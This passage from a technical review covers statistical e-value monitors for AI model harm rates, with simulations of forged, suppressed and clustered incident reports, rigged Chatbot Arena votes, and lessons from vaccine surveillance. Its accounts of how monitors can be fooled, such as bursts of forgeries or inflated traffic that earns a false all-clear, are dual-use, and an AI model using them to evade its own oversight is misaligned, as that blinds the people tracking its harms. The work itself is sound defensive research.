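Suppose the null hypothesis covers only the counts, and a user writes in a report that three colleagues had the same problem and will complain this week. The operator can use this text to predict reports that the earlier counts do not predict. An operator who would otherwise have stopped can wait for those reports, and so benefit from increases in the e-value while avoiding some of the decreases.

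Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, use a fair coin to show how advance information can raise a bettor's average wealth above its starting value of 1. Heads multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. After the first toss, a second stream of data reveals the next toss, and the bettor takes the second bet only if it will win. The final wealth is 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5 with equal probability, so it averages 1.25 instead of 1. In the running example, suppose an operator knew how many reports the next 100,000 interactions would bring, and continued only if they would raise E. Starting from 1, E would then average 1.33 at the tolerated rate.

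Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, found a similar excess without deliberate foresight. They tested whether a sequence of zeros and ones was random, using an e-process that is valid only for a summary of the data, and stopped at the first five zeros in a row. The sequence was random, but the evidence averaged 1.39 over 10,000 runs.

The false-alarm guarantee still holds whatever the operator's reason for stopping. E can be 20 or more when the operator stops only if it reaches 20 at some time, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever does. An operator who only compares E with the alarm line can therefore stop because of a news story, the text of a report or a hunch without losing the guarantee. The guarantee for a corruption tolerance also covers all times at once, so it holds under the same stopping rules.

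The problem arises when the operator uses the value of E itself, for example by averaging it with evidence from another monitor or using it as the starting capital for a later study. Outside information must not influence the bets either. If the coin bettor could adjust each stake after learning the next toss, the wealth would grow without limit and a false alarm would be certain. Starting a monitor because of a news story carries the same risk, since it amounts to betting nothing until the story appears. (Publicity that makes users report more often is a separate problem, because it changes the report rate itself.)

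### Repairing the average

Choe and Ramdas repair the average with an adjuster, which is an increasing function A that satisfies

∫₁^∞ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1.

The operator applies it to the highest value that E has reached so far, E*. One adjuster is half the square root:

A(E*) = ½√E*.

This works because p = 1/E* is the anytime-valid p-value. The probability that p ≤ u is at most u, whatever outside information the operator has. The adjusted evidence, ½/√p, therefore averages at most ∫₀¹ ½p^(−1/2) dp = 1, so it is an e-value whenever and for whatever reason the operator stops.

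The adjustment greatly weakens the evidence, and an operator who only needs an alarm has no reason to use it. For the adjusted evidence to reach 20, E* must reach 1,600. After 1.2 million interactions, this takes 28 reports instead of 22. At a true rate of 20 per million, the expected exposure rises from about 0.8 million to 1.9 million interactions. Choe and Ramdas prefer a different adjuster, which requires E* to reach only about 950 and lowered the average in their simulation from 1.39 to 0.60. They also prove that any increasing function of E* that repairs every e-process must be an adjuster, so this approach always loses some evidence.

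### Restarting the monitor

The lifetime guarantee against false alarms covers only one run. If the operator fixes the model after each genuine alarm and resets E to 1, the chance of at least one false alarm could be about 51% after 14 runs.

A monitor that never restarts can be slow to detect a rise in harm. If a model has 100,000 interactions a day and stays at the tolerated rate, log-evidence falls by about 0.31 nats a day and reaches about −112 after a year. If the harm rate then doubles, log-evidence rises by 0.39 nats a day and takes about 298 days to reach the alarm line.

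Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by letting a new bettor start at every check. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M that starts at 0 and whose average at any stopping time is at most the expected number of checks until then, provided the model stays sound. One e-detector is the total wealth of all the bettors, each of whom brings one unit. With daily checks it is

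Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1),

where Lₙ is the factor by which day n multiplies each bettor's wealth. In the running example, Lₙ is 2ᴺ · exp(−10V) for that day's N reports and V million interactions. After n days the bettors have paid in n units, and since the bets do not gain on average, their total wealth averages at most n.

The matching guarantee is a lower bound on the average run length, which is the expected number of checks before the first false alarm. If the operator checks daily and raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000, the average run length is at least 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. This is because M is at least 1,000 at the alarm, and its expected value then is at most the expected number of checks.

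A monitor with a long average time to a false alarm may still be certain to raise one eventually, and can have a high chance of raising one early. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at the first check with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is 4. An e-detector with a threshold of 4 would raise a false alarm at the first check with probability at most one quarter, because its probability of a false alarm within t checks is at most t divided by the threshold. With daily checks and a threshold of 1,000, that probability is at most 3% within 30 days and 36.5% within a year. If traffic varies, the operator can count exposure instead of days, for example by checking after every 100,000 interactions.

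The operator can reset M to 0 after each alarm. *Testing randomness* (2019) studies this kind of procedure for tests of randomness. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) cites the result that, in the long run, at most one in c checks raises a false alarm, where c is the threshold.

Shin and colleagues also describe how to keep the lifetime guarantee by giving the bettors starting capitals that add up to at most 1. For example, the bettor who arrives on day j could start with 1/(j(j + 1)). The alarm line is then 20 again, but later bettors start with less and take longer to reach it. The table gives first-order estimates of the wait for an alarm after the harm rate doubles, with 100,000 interactions a day.

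| Method | Guarantee while the model is sound | Wait if the rate doubles after 1 year | Wait if it doubles after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process, never restarted | at most 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 298 days | 2,907 days |
| E-detector with threshold 1,000 | at least 1,000 days to a false alarm on average | 18 days | 18 days |
| Bettors who share one unit of capital | at most 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 38 days | 50 days |

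In this example, the lifetime guarantee adds about three weeks of delay after one year. It can also cover repeated restarts if each new run uses only bettors that have not yet started. The e-detector is better if three more weeks of harm would be worse than an occasional false alarm.

Forged reports affect an e-detector much as they affect E. Each forged report at most doubles every bettor's wealth, so an alarm threshold of 1,000 × 2ᴮ withstands up to B forgeries since the last restart. The higher threshold of 1,000 helps only a little against bursts, because 12 reports on the first day are enough to pass it.

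### Watching several kinds of harm

An operator may want separate harm-rate limits for, say, dangerous medical advice, privacy leaks, fraud and malware. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false alarm across these four categories to at most α = 5% is to test each one at α/4, which raises its alarm threshold from 20 to 80.

The operator can also average the four e-values and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. This alarm never comes later than the first alarm under the divided α, because a single e-value of 80 lifts the average to at least 20. It can come sooner, for example when the e-values are 40, 30, 8 and 2, which average 20 although none reaches 80. The averaged alarm shows that at least one category is over its limit but doesn't identify which.

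The e-BH method can identify categories with less evidence for each. It finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least 80/k, then flags those k categories. It would flag two categories with e-values of 45 and 42, although it could flag neither alone. However, e-BH controls only the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged categories that are within their limits. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) bounds this rate by α times the share of all categories that are within their limits, which is 3.75% if three of the four are.

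Averaging and e-BH both require each e-process to be valid given the information from all categories. Reports of privacy leaks this week may predict reports of fraud next week, just as the second stream predicted the coin. If the fraud monitor's null hypothesis conditions only on past fraud reports, stopping because of a privacy leak uses information that the hypothesis doesn't account for. Dividing α still works, because each category's false-alarm guarantee still holds. The guarantee for the average can fail, and Wang and colleagues show that the false discovery rate of e-BH can rise by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, from 5% to about 10.4%. Adjusting each e-process before averaging or applying e-BH restores both guarantees.

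With e-detectors, the operator has to accept a different kind of error limit, the average run length, which is the average time before a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that if the operator runs a separate detector for each category, setting each one's average run length approximately controls the total number of false alarms. Four detectors with average run lengths of 1,000 days each could together give a false alarm about every 250 days.

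*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no method with a finite average run length can keep the false discovery rate below 100% for every stopping rule, because if every category is sound and the operator stops at the first alarm, everything flagged is false. The paper therefore limits the error divided by the expected monitoring time. To keep the false discovery rate at 5% for any stopping rule with an expected duration of up to a year of daily checks, the operator would replace α with 0.05/365. A category would then need an e-detector value of 29,200 to be flagged on its own.

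### Declaring the model safe

The absence of an alarm is not evidence that the harm rate is acceptable, and even a very low E only rules out the feared rate. In the running example, 1/E is an e-process for the hypothesis that the rate is at least 20 per million, so the operator can reject that hypothesis once E falls to 1/20. But E typically falls that far after about 1.8 million interactions even when the model causes 12 harmful events per million, which is over the limit.

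To declare the rate acceptable, the operator has to test the opposite null hypothesis, that the harm rate is at least 10 per million. Wang and colleagues make this reversal for averages by changing the sign of the influence function. For report counts, the operator chooses a factor below 1. If they expect about 4 reports per million, the e-process is

E = 0.4ᴺ · exp(6V).

Each report now lowers E, and each stretch of use without reports raises it. At a rate of 10 reports per million interactions, the average of E is exactly 1, and at higher rates it is lower. If reports arrive at 4 per million, log E grows by 2.34 nats per million interactions, and the operator can declare the model safe after about 1.3 million interactions.

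Forged reports can only delay this decision, but suppressed reports can now cause a false one. If up to 20% of genuine reports never reach the log, a model at the limit may produce only 8 reports per million. The operator therefore has to show that reports run below 8:

E = 0.5ᴺ · exp(4V).

At 4 reports per million, log-evidence now grows by only 1.23 nats per million interactions, and the all-clear takes about 2.4 million. The next table gives the expected number of interactions, in millions, for other cases, with the bet tuned to the actual report rate. (For a rate of zero, this means staking everything, so a single report would reduce E to zero.)

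| Reports per million interactions | No suppression allowed for | Up to 20% | Up to 50% | Up to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 2.6 | impossible |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 28 | impossible |
| 6 | 3.2 | 11 | impossible | impossible |

With no limit on suppression, an empty log cannot show that the model is safe, because a model with any harm rate could have produced it. Users who never report harm have the same effect as someone who deletes reports. If only 10% of harmful events lead to a report, the operator needs the last column. No all-clear is possible under the most cautious assumption for it, which is that no harmful event produces a report. The cautious assumption for an alarm was the reverse, that every harmful event produces one.

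A limit on the share of reports suppressed also does not cover someone who hides every report for a week. The operator can instead assume a limit on the number of missing reports, as for forgeries. Each report multiplies E by 0.4, so each missing report makes E 2.5 times too large. After 5 million interactions and 20 reports, the all-clear would still hold with up to nine reports missing.

Inflated exposure is just as dangerous. With the same factor, half a million harmless automated requests raise E from 1 to 20, so a company could get an all-clear by sending traffic to its own model. Even with an accurate count of genuine use, the all-clear applies only to the average harm rate so far, and an updated model needs a new test.

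An operator who cannot limit how many reports are suppressed can have reviewers label a random sample of interactions instead. If none of about 300,000 sampled interactions is harmful, the operator can conclude at the 5% level that the harm rate is below 10 per million. This conclusion does not depend on incident reports, but it requires reviewers to recognise harm from the conversation alone.

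## Experiments with simulated attacks and recorded data streams

The proofs so far guarantee a false-alarm level only when their assumptions hold. Experiments can measure how much slower protection makes a monitor and how badly an unprotected monitor fails. They can also test whether real data satisfy the assumptions, and the results of those tests are discouraging.

### Outliers at a steady rate

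Saha and Ramdas tested their clipped likelihood ratio on the harm scores used above, whose mean is 0 for a sound model and 1 for a harmful one. They replaced a small share of the scores with draws from a Cauchy distribution centred at −1 with a scale of 10, which often produces values far outside the normal range. When the model was sound and 1% of the scores were outliers, evidence from the clipped test did not grow, while evidence from the ordinary test swung widely.

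This is a weak check on false alarms. The curves average only ten runs, and a test with a 26% chance of a false alarm per run would still raise none in ten runs about one time in twenty. The outliers are also milder than a deliberate attack. About half of them fall below the floor of the clipped ratio and 40% above its ceiling, so their effects partly cancel. The test's factor averages about 0.97 here, whereas the guarantee covers attacks that raise the average to 1. We therefore have to rely on the proof for the false-alarm level.

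Protection against corrupted reports also slows the test. Saha and Ramdas show this slowdown in growth curves for ε between 0.1% and 10%. Their formula gives the following first-order estimates of how many scores a harmful model must produce before the test raises an alarm.

| Corruption allowed for (ε) | Ceiling on one score's factor | Scores needed, clean data | Scores needed, with a share ε of Cauchy outliers |
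|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 6.0 | unpredictable |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 4.85 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 1.87 | 16 | 19 |

An allowance of 10% makes the wait almost three times as long. In further runs, evidence grew about as fast when the test estimated the harmful mean by the median of past scores as when it was given the true mean. Evidence also grew steadily when each observation consisted of 5, 10 or 15 scores and outliers made up 10% of the data.

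Wang and Ramdas ran similar experiments on estimating an average. Their genuine data had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and one observation in nine was instead drawn from a skewed distribution so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. The robust confidence sequence contained the true mean throughout, while an ordinary one did not. For mostly clean data at this ε, the robust formula gives a wide interval of about 6, or two standard deviations. In a setting with one corrupt observation in 36, a competing method based on trimmed means gave no interval for roughly the first 2,000 observations because it would have discarded all of them. After that, its intervals were far wider than the robust sequence's.

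Wang and Ramdas also confirmed that the size of the bets should stay constant. In a version of the experiment with outliers centred at 1,000, the interval kept a steady width when the bets were constant and widened when they shrank or grew over time. These plots illustrate the theory but do not measure error rates.

The fast detection in these experiments does not extend to yes/no labels for rare harms, where corruption at ε = 1% could account for any plausible harm rate. The experiments are relevant to an operator who has a classifier score every conversation and whose scores shift noticeably when the model goes wrong.

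### Bursts of forged votes and altered votes

Khosravi and Huo tested attacks that a steady rate of outliers cannot represent. They simulated 5,000 votes between two equally good models, so any claim that one was better was false, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The attacker used 20 votes in one of three ways: in a burst timed to do the most damage to ordinary betting, scattered at random, or to turn the promoted model's first 20 losses into wins.

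Four methods were tested against these attacks: ordinary betting, a test that allows for a fixed chance of corruption at each vote, and Khosravi and Huo's two certificates, one with a deduction for forged votes and the other with a deduction for altered votes. A certificate is in error if the number of corrupt votes it is supposed to withstand is at least the actual number. The table gives the share of runs with an error.

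| Attack with 20 votes | Ordinary betting | Per-vote robust test | Certificate for forged votes | Certificate for altered votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Timed burst of forged wins | 33% | 27% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Forged wins at random times | 6.2% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Losses altered to wins | 98% | 98% | 94% | 2.8% |

Each forged win multiplied the wealth by 1.1, so 20 of them multiplied it by 6.7, and genuine votes had to multiply it by only about 3 instead of 20. Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to 34%, close to the observed failure rate of 33%. With 40 forged wins, ordinary betting failed in every run.

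The per-vote robust test did little better, even though Khosravi and Huo gave it the attacker's true budget. That budget was 20 of 5,000 votes, or 0.4%, and an allowance of that size lowers each factor by only 0.0008. Such an allowance is enough when the forgeries are scattered. With 100 of them, the robust test erred in 1.4% of runs and ordinary betting in 15.6%. But in a burst the forgeries arrive together, and the allowance on those few votes is negligible.

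As the theory predicts, the certificate for forged votes failed when votes were altered instead. The version that averages 14 bets failed 94% of the time, compared with 37% for a version with one small bet. The average includes large bets, for which the deduction falls further short. With a bet of 1, an altered vote adds 0.69 nats more than the certificate deducts, compared with 0.11 nats for a bet of 0.2. Choosing the wrong kind of deduction is therefore riskier for an operator who spreads bets to detect problems of unknown size.

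In the running example, each report doubles the evidence, so 20 of these forged votes do about as much damage as two or three forged reports. The failure under alterations is easier to avoid when harm is rare, because the larger deduction then removes almost no extra evidence.

Khosravi and Huo also simulated a developer who publishes the best of 27 variants when none is better than the competitor. Without a correction, the developer made a false claim in 52% of runs. Raising the alarm line 27-fold reduced this to 2.5%.

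### A replay of real votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Khosravi and Huo computed tolerances from its public file of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They could certify a leader in 17 of the 20 pairs of models with the most votes.

The tolerances varied greatly. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 57.7% of the points against the smaller Llama 3 8B over 14,858 votes (a tie counts as half a point), and the claim that it is better would still hold with up to 2,056 forged votes or 1,009 altered ones. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus won 51.5% against a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 over 7,190 votes, and that claim would hold with at most 11 forged votes. For comparison, Khosravi and Huo cite a simulated attack on the same site in which 381 rigged votes raised a low-ranked model four places.

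Keeping the guarantee valid at all times only slightly reduced the number of forged votes a claim could tolerate. For pairs with a tolerance above 500, the tolerance was 90–97% of that of an ordinary 95% interval computed once at the end. Making many claims at once reduced the tolerance more. On its own, the claim that GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet would survive 53 forged votes. When the guarantee had to cover all 16,512 possible claims about pairs of models, the evidence no longer supported that claim at all.

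The replay with rigged votes used three pairs of models with about 6,000 votes each. Khosravi and Huo drew votes at random from each pair's record and then rigged them in favour of the slightly weaker model. The next table shows how often each method declared the weaker model better, averaged over the three pairs with 1,000 replays per pair.

| Method | No rigging | 100 forged in a burst | 400 forged in a burst | 100 altered |
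|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval, updated every 50 votes | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary betting | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Per-vote robust test | 1% | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| Certificate for forged votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Certificate for altered votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

One hundred votes are less than 2% of a pair's record. Even fewer changes were enough in replays of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Changing the results of the first five questions that the weaker model lost made the ordinary interval wrong at some point in 35% of replays, and changing ten did so in 92%. These changes come early, when the interval is based on few answers, and a single error is enough to mislead someone who reads the interval continuously.

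An attacker can also try to undermine a true claim. To remove the certificate for Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B, the attacker would have to add 1,986 forged losses, about equal to the tolerance. After a burst of 800 forged losses halfway through the record, the tolerance stayed above zero and took about 2,200 genuine votes to return to half its earlier value.

The replays have realistically uneven numbers of votes and many ties, but the attacks are invented because logs of real attacks are not public. Harm reports are also far rarer than votes, so an alarm based on an incident log would usually withstand far fewer forged reports.

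Drawing votes at random also makes each vote independent of the one before, so the replay cannot show what happens when real records depend on one another.

### Alarms on streams that nobody attacked

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran an anytime-valid monitor on five recorded series, including weather, road traffic and electricity use. Three AI forecasting models predicted each series, and a correction algorithm adjusted their forecasts as new values arrived. The monitor tracked the forecast errors. The algorithm treated each alarm as a sign that conditions had changed and adapted faster.

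The monitor tested the null hypothesis that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. At each step, it ranked the new error among the latest 250 and bet that unusually large errors would occur more often than expected under the null hypothesis. It raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, then reset its wealth to 1.

Han and Qu tested three versions of the system with three random seeds for each combination of series and forecasting model, for a total of 135 runs. If the errors had been exchangeable, about 7 runs at most should have produced an alarm. All 135 did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. The runs are not independent, since they reuse five series, but alarms in every run are still strong evidence that the errors were not exchangeable.

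Real series do change, so some alarms may have been correct. Han and Qu ran two control experiments to narrow down the cause. When they fed the monitor independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the code was not at fault. They then ran the whole system on artificial data with a fixed pattern and independent noise, so there was no change to detect. It raised an alarm in all 60 runs, always within the first 67 steps.

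The errors were not exchangeable even though the data were stable. Each forecast covered 96 future steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, and one surprising value affected many errors in a row. The correction algorithm was also updated with each error before it made the next forecast. Han and Qu do not separate these causes. The alarms were technically correct, but they were useless as a sign of changing conditions.

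Using a different detector did not help. Han and Qu replayed the same streams through two e-detectors, one of which sums the wealth of bettors who start at every step. Both raised alarms in all 135 runs at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At 10,000, the summing detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, whereas exchangeable errors would be expected to produce between 1 and 5. Both detectors worked correctly on independent scores.

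The response to the alarms did more harm than the alarms themselves. During one disturbance in the weather series, repeated alarms kept the algorithm adapting quickly, and its error with one forecasting model rose to 12 times that of the unmonitored version. With the other two models, the corrections grew out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this mainly to the step that reset the algorithm's estimate of its own uncertainty. An operator who connects an alarm to an automatic update or rollback should therefore test what a series of false alarms would do.

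Limiting the influence of single observations, as Huber proposed, worked better. Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the values with isolated spikes, which raised the unprotected algorithm's error on the traffic series to almost five times its clean level. A simple cutoff, without e-values, kept the increase to 5% or less on every series. But when the corrupted values formed one continuous block, errors on two of the series rose to 9 to 20 times their clean level in every version tested. The vote simulations showed the same weakness to bursts.

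### Why a larger ε need not help

The parameter ε limits how far the distribution of the next observation, given all earlier ones, may be from the one the null hypothesis describes. Dependent data can exceed this limit at every step, even if their overall distribution is exactly right, so a robust test can't always treat dependence as a mild form of corruption.

Suppose a sound model's harm scores follow the standard normal distribution over a long period, but each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. After a score of 0, the next score is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.44, which puts its distribution at a total-variation distance of 38% from the standard normal. After a score of 1, the distance is 55%. Both distances are far above the 19% limit on ε for these scores, so no usable ε is large enough to cover even one step.

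The monitor of harm reports remains valid when reports are dependent, as long as the report rate, given the past, stays within the tolerated level. It does not require exchangeable data, so the forecast study does not show that it would fail. But an ordinary incident log can still violate the condition on the report rate, because one fault often harms several people.

### Clusters of honest reports

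Suppose that each fault in a sound model leads to k genuine reports at the same moment, and that the average is still 10 reports per million interactions. Faults then arrive at a rate of 10/k per million interactions, and each multiplies E by 2ᵏ. The k-th root of E doubles with each fault and shrinks by a factor of e^(−10/k) per million interactions, so it is an ordinary e-process for the number of faults and its average stays at 1.

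E reaches 20 exactly when its k-th root reaches 20^(1/k), which by Ville's inequality has probability at most 20^(−1/k). The probability is also at least half that bound, because the root rises only by doubling and so is less than twice the threshold when it crosses.

| Reports per fault | Probability of a false alarm at the tolerated rate | Alarm line that restores the 5% limit | Expected exposure before an alarm at a true rate of 20 (millions) |
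|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5–5% | 20 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 11–22% | 400 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 27–55% | 3.2 million | 3.9 |
| 10 | 37–74% | 10 trillion | 7.8 |

The third column applies the usual threshold of 20 to the k-th root of E, so the operator raises the alarm when E reaches 20ᵏ. This test remains valid if clusters vary in size, as long as none exceeds k reports and the faults arrive independently. The last column assumes the higher threshold.

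Allowing for a forged share η does not fix the original monitor, for the same reason that it fails against bursts of forgeries. Counting the extra reports as corrupt does not work well either, because with two reports per fault, the extra reports make up half of the log. When half of the log is corrupt, no monitor can detect a doubling of the harm rate.

If the extra reports describe a single event, the operator can merge them and return to the alarm line of 20. But if a fault harmed ten different people, merging would hide real harm. The operator must then either accept the longer wait or monitor the number of faults separately from the number of people harmed per fault.

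### Late reports

The forecast errors depended on one another partly because each forecast covered 96 steps. When Han and Qu withheld the true values until all 96 steps had passed, the corrections in the weather series no longer went out of control, although monitoring still made the errors larger.

Harm reports can also arrive long after the interaction. For a single e-process that the operator never restarts, the only effect of a constant delay is a later alarm. Today's log is then an earlier log with additional exposure, so E is lower than it would have been without the delay.

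An e-detector is more vulnerable, because new bettors start every day without having lost anything on earlier exposure. Suppose reports arrive 30 days late and use of a model drops from 100,000 to 10,000 interactions a day. At the tolerated rate, one report a day keeps arriving for a month, although the current exposure would produce only one every ten days. A new bettor's log-evidence grows by about 0.59 nats a day, so its evidence passes the threshold of 1,000 in roughly 12 days. Restarting an e-process after fixing a model creates the same problem, since late reports about the old version count against the new one. The operator can avoid both problems by matching each report to the day of the interaction and counting a day only after its reports have had time to arrive.

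### Testing the monitor itself

Han and Qu recommend running the deployed monitor on data for which the null hypothesis is true, for as long as it would run in actual use, and publishing the number of alarms. For a harm monitor, engineers could generate artificial reports at exactly 10 per million interactions and send them through the real software that merges duplicates, sorts reports and counts exposure.

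Such a test needs many runs. If 60 runs produce no alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm probability is 4.9%, which is barely enough to support a 5% guarantee. A single alarm would raise the limit to 7.7%. With 10,000 runs, as in the vote simulations, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 0.2 percentage points.

Simulated reports contain only the clusters and delays that the engineers thought to include, whereas recorded logs also contain ones they didn't think of. But the operator can count false alarms on a recorded log only if they know from another source that the harm rate was within the limit at the time.

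## Observation from vaccine, drug and device surveillance

Vaccine researchers can get that outside knowledge by monitoring outcomes that vaccines do not cause, such as a bruised toe. An alarm about bruised toes is almost certainly false. In checks of this kind, and in two decades of sequential testing on health records, forgery has rarely been documented as a cause of false alarms. Poor estimates of the normal rate, changes in how outcomes are recorded and differences in who reports them have caused far more.

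### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines vaccination and diagnosis records from several US health plans. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) founded it with four plans in 1990, and it grew to cover more than nine million people at a time. In 2005 it began routinely testing new data in near real time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how the team started with Wald's sequential test, which compares one fixed increase in risk with no increase. Two versions of the test, one set to detect a 20% increase and the other a doubling, then led to opposite conclusions about the same vaccine. If the true increase is 20%, the assumption of no increase fits the data worse than a 20% increase but better than a doubling. The monitor in the running example has the same weakness at 12 harmful events per million interactions.

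Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the team, replaced the fixed increase with whichever one fits the data best. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, define the statistic of this maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, as the largest log-likelihood ratio over all risks r of at least 1, where 1 is the normal risk. For N reports when Λ₀ are expected, the best-fitting r is N/Λ₀, which gives

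LLR = N ln(N/Λ₀) − (N − Λ₀),

or 0 if N is below Λ₀. The clean example, with 23 reports where 12 are expected, has an LLR of 3.96. The doubling bet gave almost the same log-evidence, 3.94, because 23/12 is close to 2.

A likelihood ratio for a fixed r averages 1 under the null hypothesis, but choosing r after seeing the data raises the average above 1. The maximised ratio is therefore not an e-value, and Ville's inequality can't be used to set its alarm line. Analysts can set the line by simulation instead, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) explains. They simulate, say, a million monitoring periods in which the vaccine is harmless, record the highest LLR in each, and choose a line that at most 5% of the periods cross.

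This method requires a schedule and an end date. Lieu and colleagues used a threshold of 2.86 for monitoring that would end after one expected case, and 3.3 for monitoring that would end after five. Without an end date, the maximised ratio would eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance. The averaged likelihood ratio of Lindon and Kallus also avoids guessing the size of the problem, but it needs no end date and its threshold stays at 3.00.

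The maximised test gives great weight to early reports, because one or two reports imply a very large r when almost none are expected. In the study by Lieu and colleagues, one vaccinated patient had a low platelet count by week 12, which gave an LLR of 1.58. A second case that week would have raised it to 4.45, above the line of 2.86, so a duplicate record could have caused a false alarm. In the running example, where the line is 3.3, one report within the first 1,400 interactions would be enough to cross it. Some vaccine monitors guard against this by requiring at least two or three cases before they signal.

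### Ten signals, nine of them false

The Vaccine Safety Datalink counts diagnoses among all vaccinated members of the participating health plans, whether or not anyone files a report. Its data therefore include the number of people vaccinated and allow comparisons between groups. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports that patients, doctors and manufacturers submit, and does not record how many people were vaccinated.

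Weekly testing had one clear success, with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. According to Davis, children who received it had about twice the risk of seizures (ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73) of those given the same protection in two separate injections. The CDC then recommended separate injections for young children's first dose, unless parents preferred the combined one.

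The Datalink also reassured officials about a meningitis vaccine after VAERS received reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and usually temporary paralysis. Lieu and colleagues found no cases in the 42 days after each of almost 120,000 doses. This is weak evidence of safety, because only about 0.2 cases would be expected at the normal rate of 1.4 per 100,000 person-years. Even if the vaccine had raised the risk tenfold, there would have been a 15% chance of seeing no cases.

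*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Of the ten signals that arose, one led to a change in national vaccination policy and nine were spurious. If each of the 25 to 35 tests had a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, chance alone would have produced fewer than two false signals on average. Yih and colleagues attribute the spurious signals to chance, imprecise background rates, changes over time in true incidence or in coding, unsuitable comparison groups, other confounding, and wrongly coded diagnoses.

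Only a detailed investigation of each signal could reveal this, and many users of the method skip that step. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) reviews 18 studies that monitored vaccines in this way. Eleven used some form of MaxSPRT, and two thirds of the studies reported no further evaluation of their signals with a stronger design. The method is still in use, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026) applies it monthly. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2012) describes a study of about eight million insured people in which MaxSPRT found the known risks of four out of five drugs. It also gave no signal for two drugs chosen as harmless controls, but two controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

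### Negative controls and empirical calibration

Before relying on their system, the Datalink team tested it on whooping cough vaccines whose risks they already knew. The older vaccine causes more seizures than its replacement, but the first results showed the reverse. Davis attributes this to health plans that had become better at recording seizures by the time the newer vaccine arrived. The team found the true difference only after correcting for this trend. An operator who adds a "report a problem" button in the same month as a new model version would have the same problem, because reports could rise even if the new version were no more harmful.

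Negative controls are outcomes that the vaccine does not cause, so every signal about them is false, and they can be used to measure how common such errors are. In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) compared the rates of 93 negative controls after four kinds of vaccination with historical rates in four large US databases. They also simulated safety problems by adding cases that raised the rate to 1.5, 2 or 4 times its original level.

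The comparisons missed at most 20% of the artificial problems, but most versions flagged between 20% and 100% of the negative controls. After adjusting for age and sex, 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40%. Another adjustment counted historical cases only in the period after a visit to a doctor, to resemble the period after a vaccination. For the swine flu vaccine, this reduced the share of negative controls flagged from 100% to 50% in one database but increased it from 50% to 80% in another.

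Schuemie and colleagues separated this systematic error from the error that repeated looks cause. They tested the same number of negative controls after swine flu vaccination, with nine monthly looks and a target error rate of 5%. One design compared rates in vaccinated people with historical rates, and the other compared the four weeks after vaccination with other weeks for the same people.

| Adjustment | False signals, historical rates | False signals, same people |
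|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With historical rates, a correct sequential test removed less than half of the excess false signals. Calibration, which corrects for systematic error, removed more. The final rate of 5.4% is 5 of 93 outcomes, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

Empirical calibration treats the bias of a comparison as a random quantity. The true rate ratio for each negative control is 1, so any departure of the estimate from 1 beyond chance is bias. Schuemie and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of this bias, τ. They then simulate harmless monitoring periods in which the expected count is multiplied by e^τ, and use these to set a new alarm threshold for MaxSPRT. The more bias the negative controls show, the higher the threshold and the harder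 it is to detect real problems. Li and colleagues found that calibration reduced false signals to about the intended level but increased the share of missed problems in every scenario.

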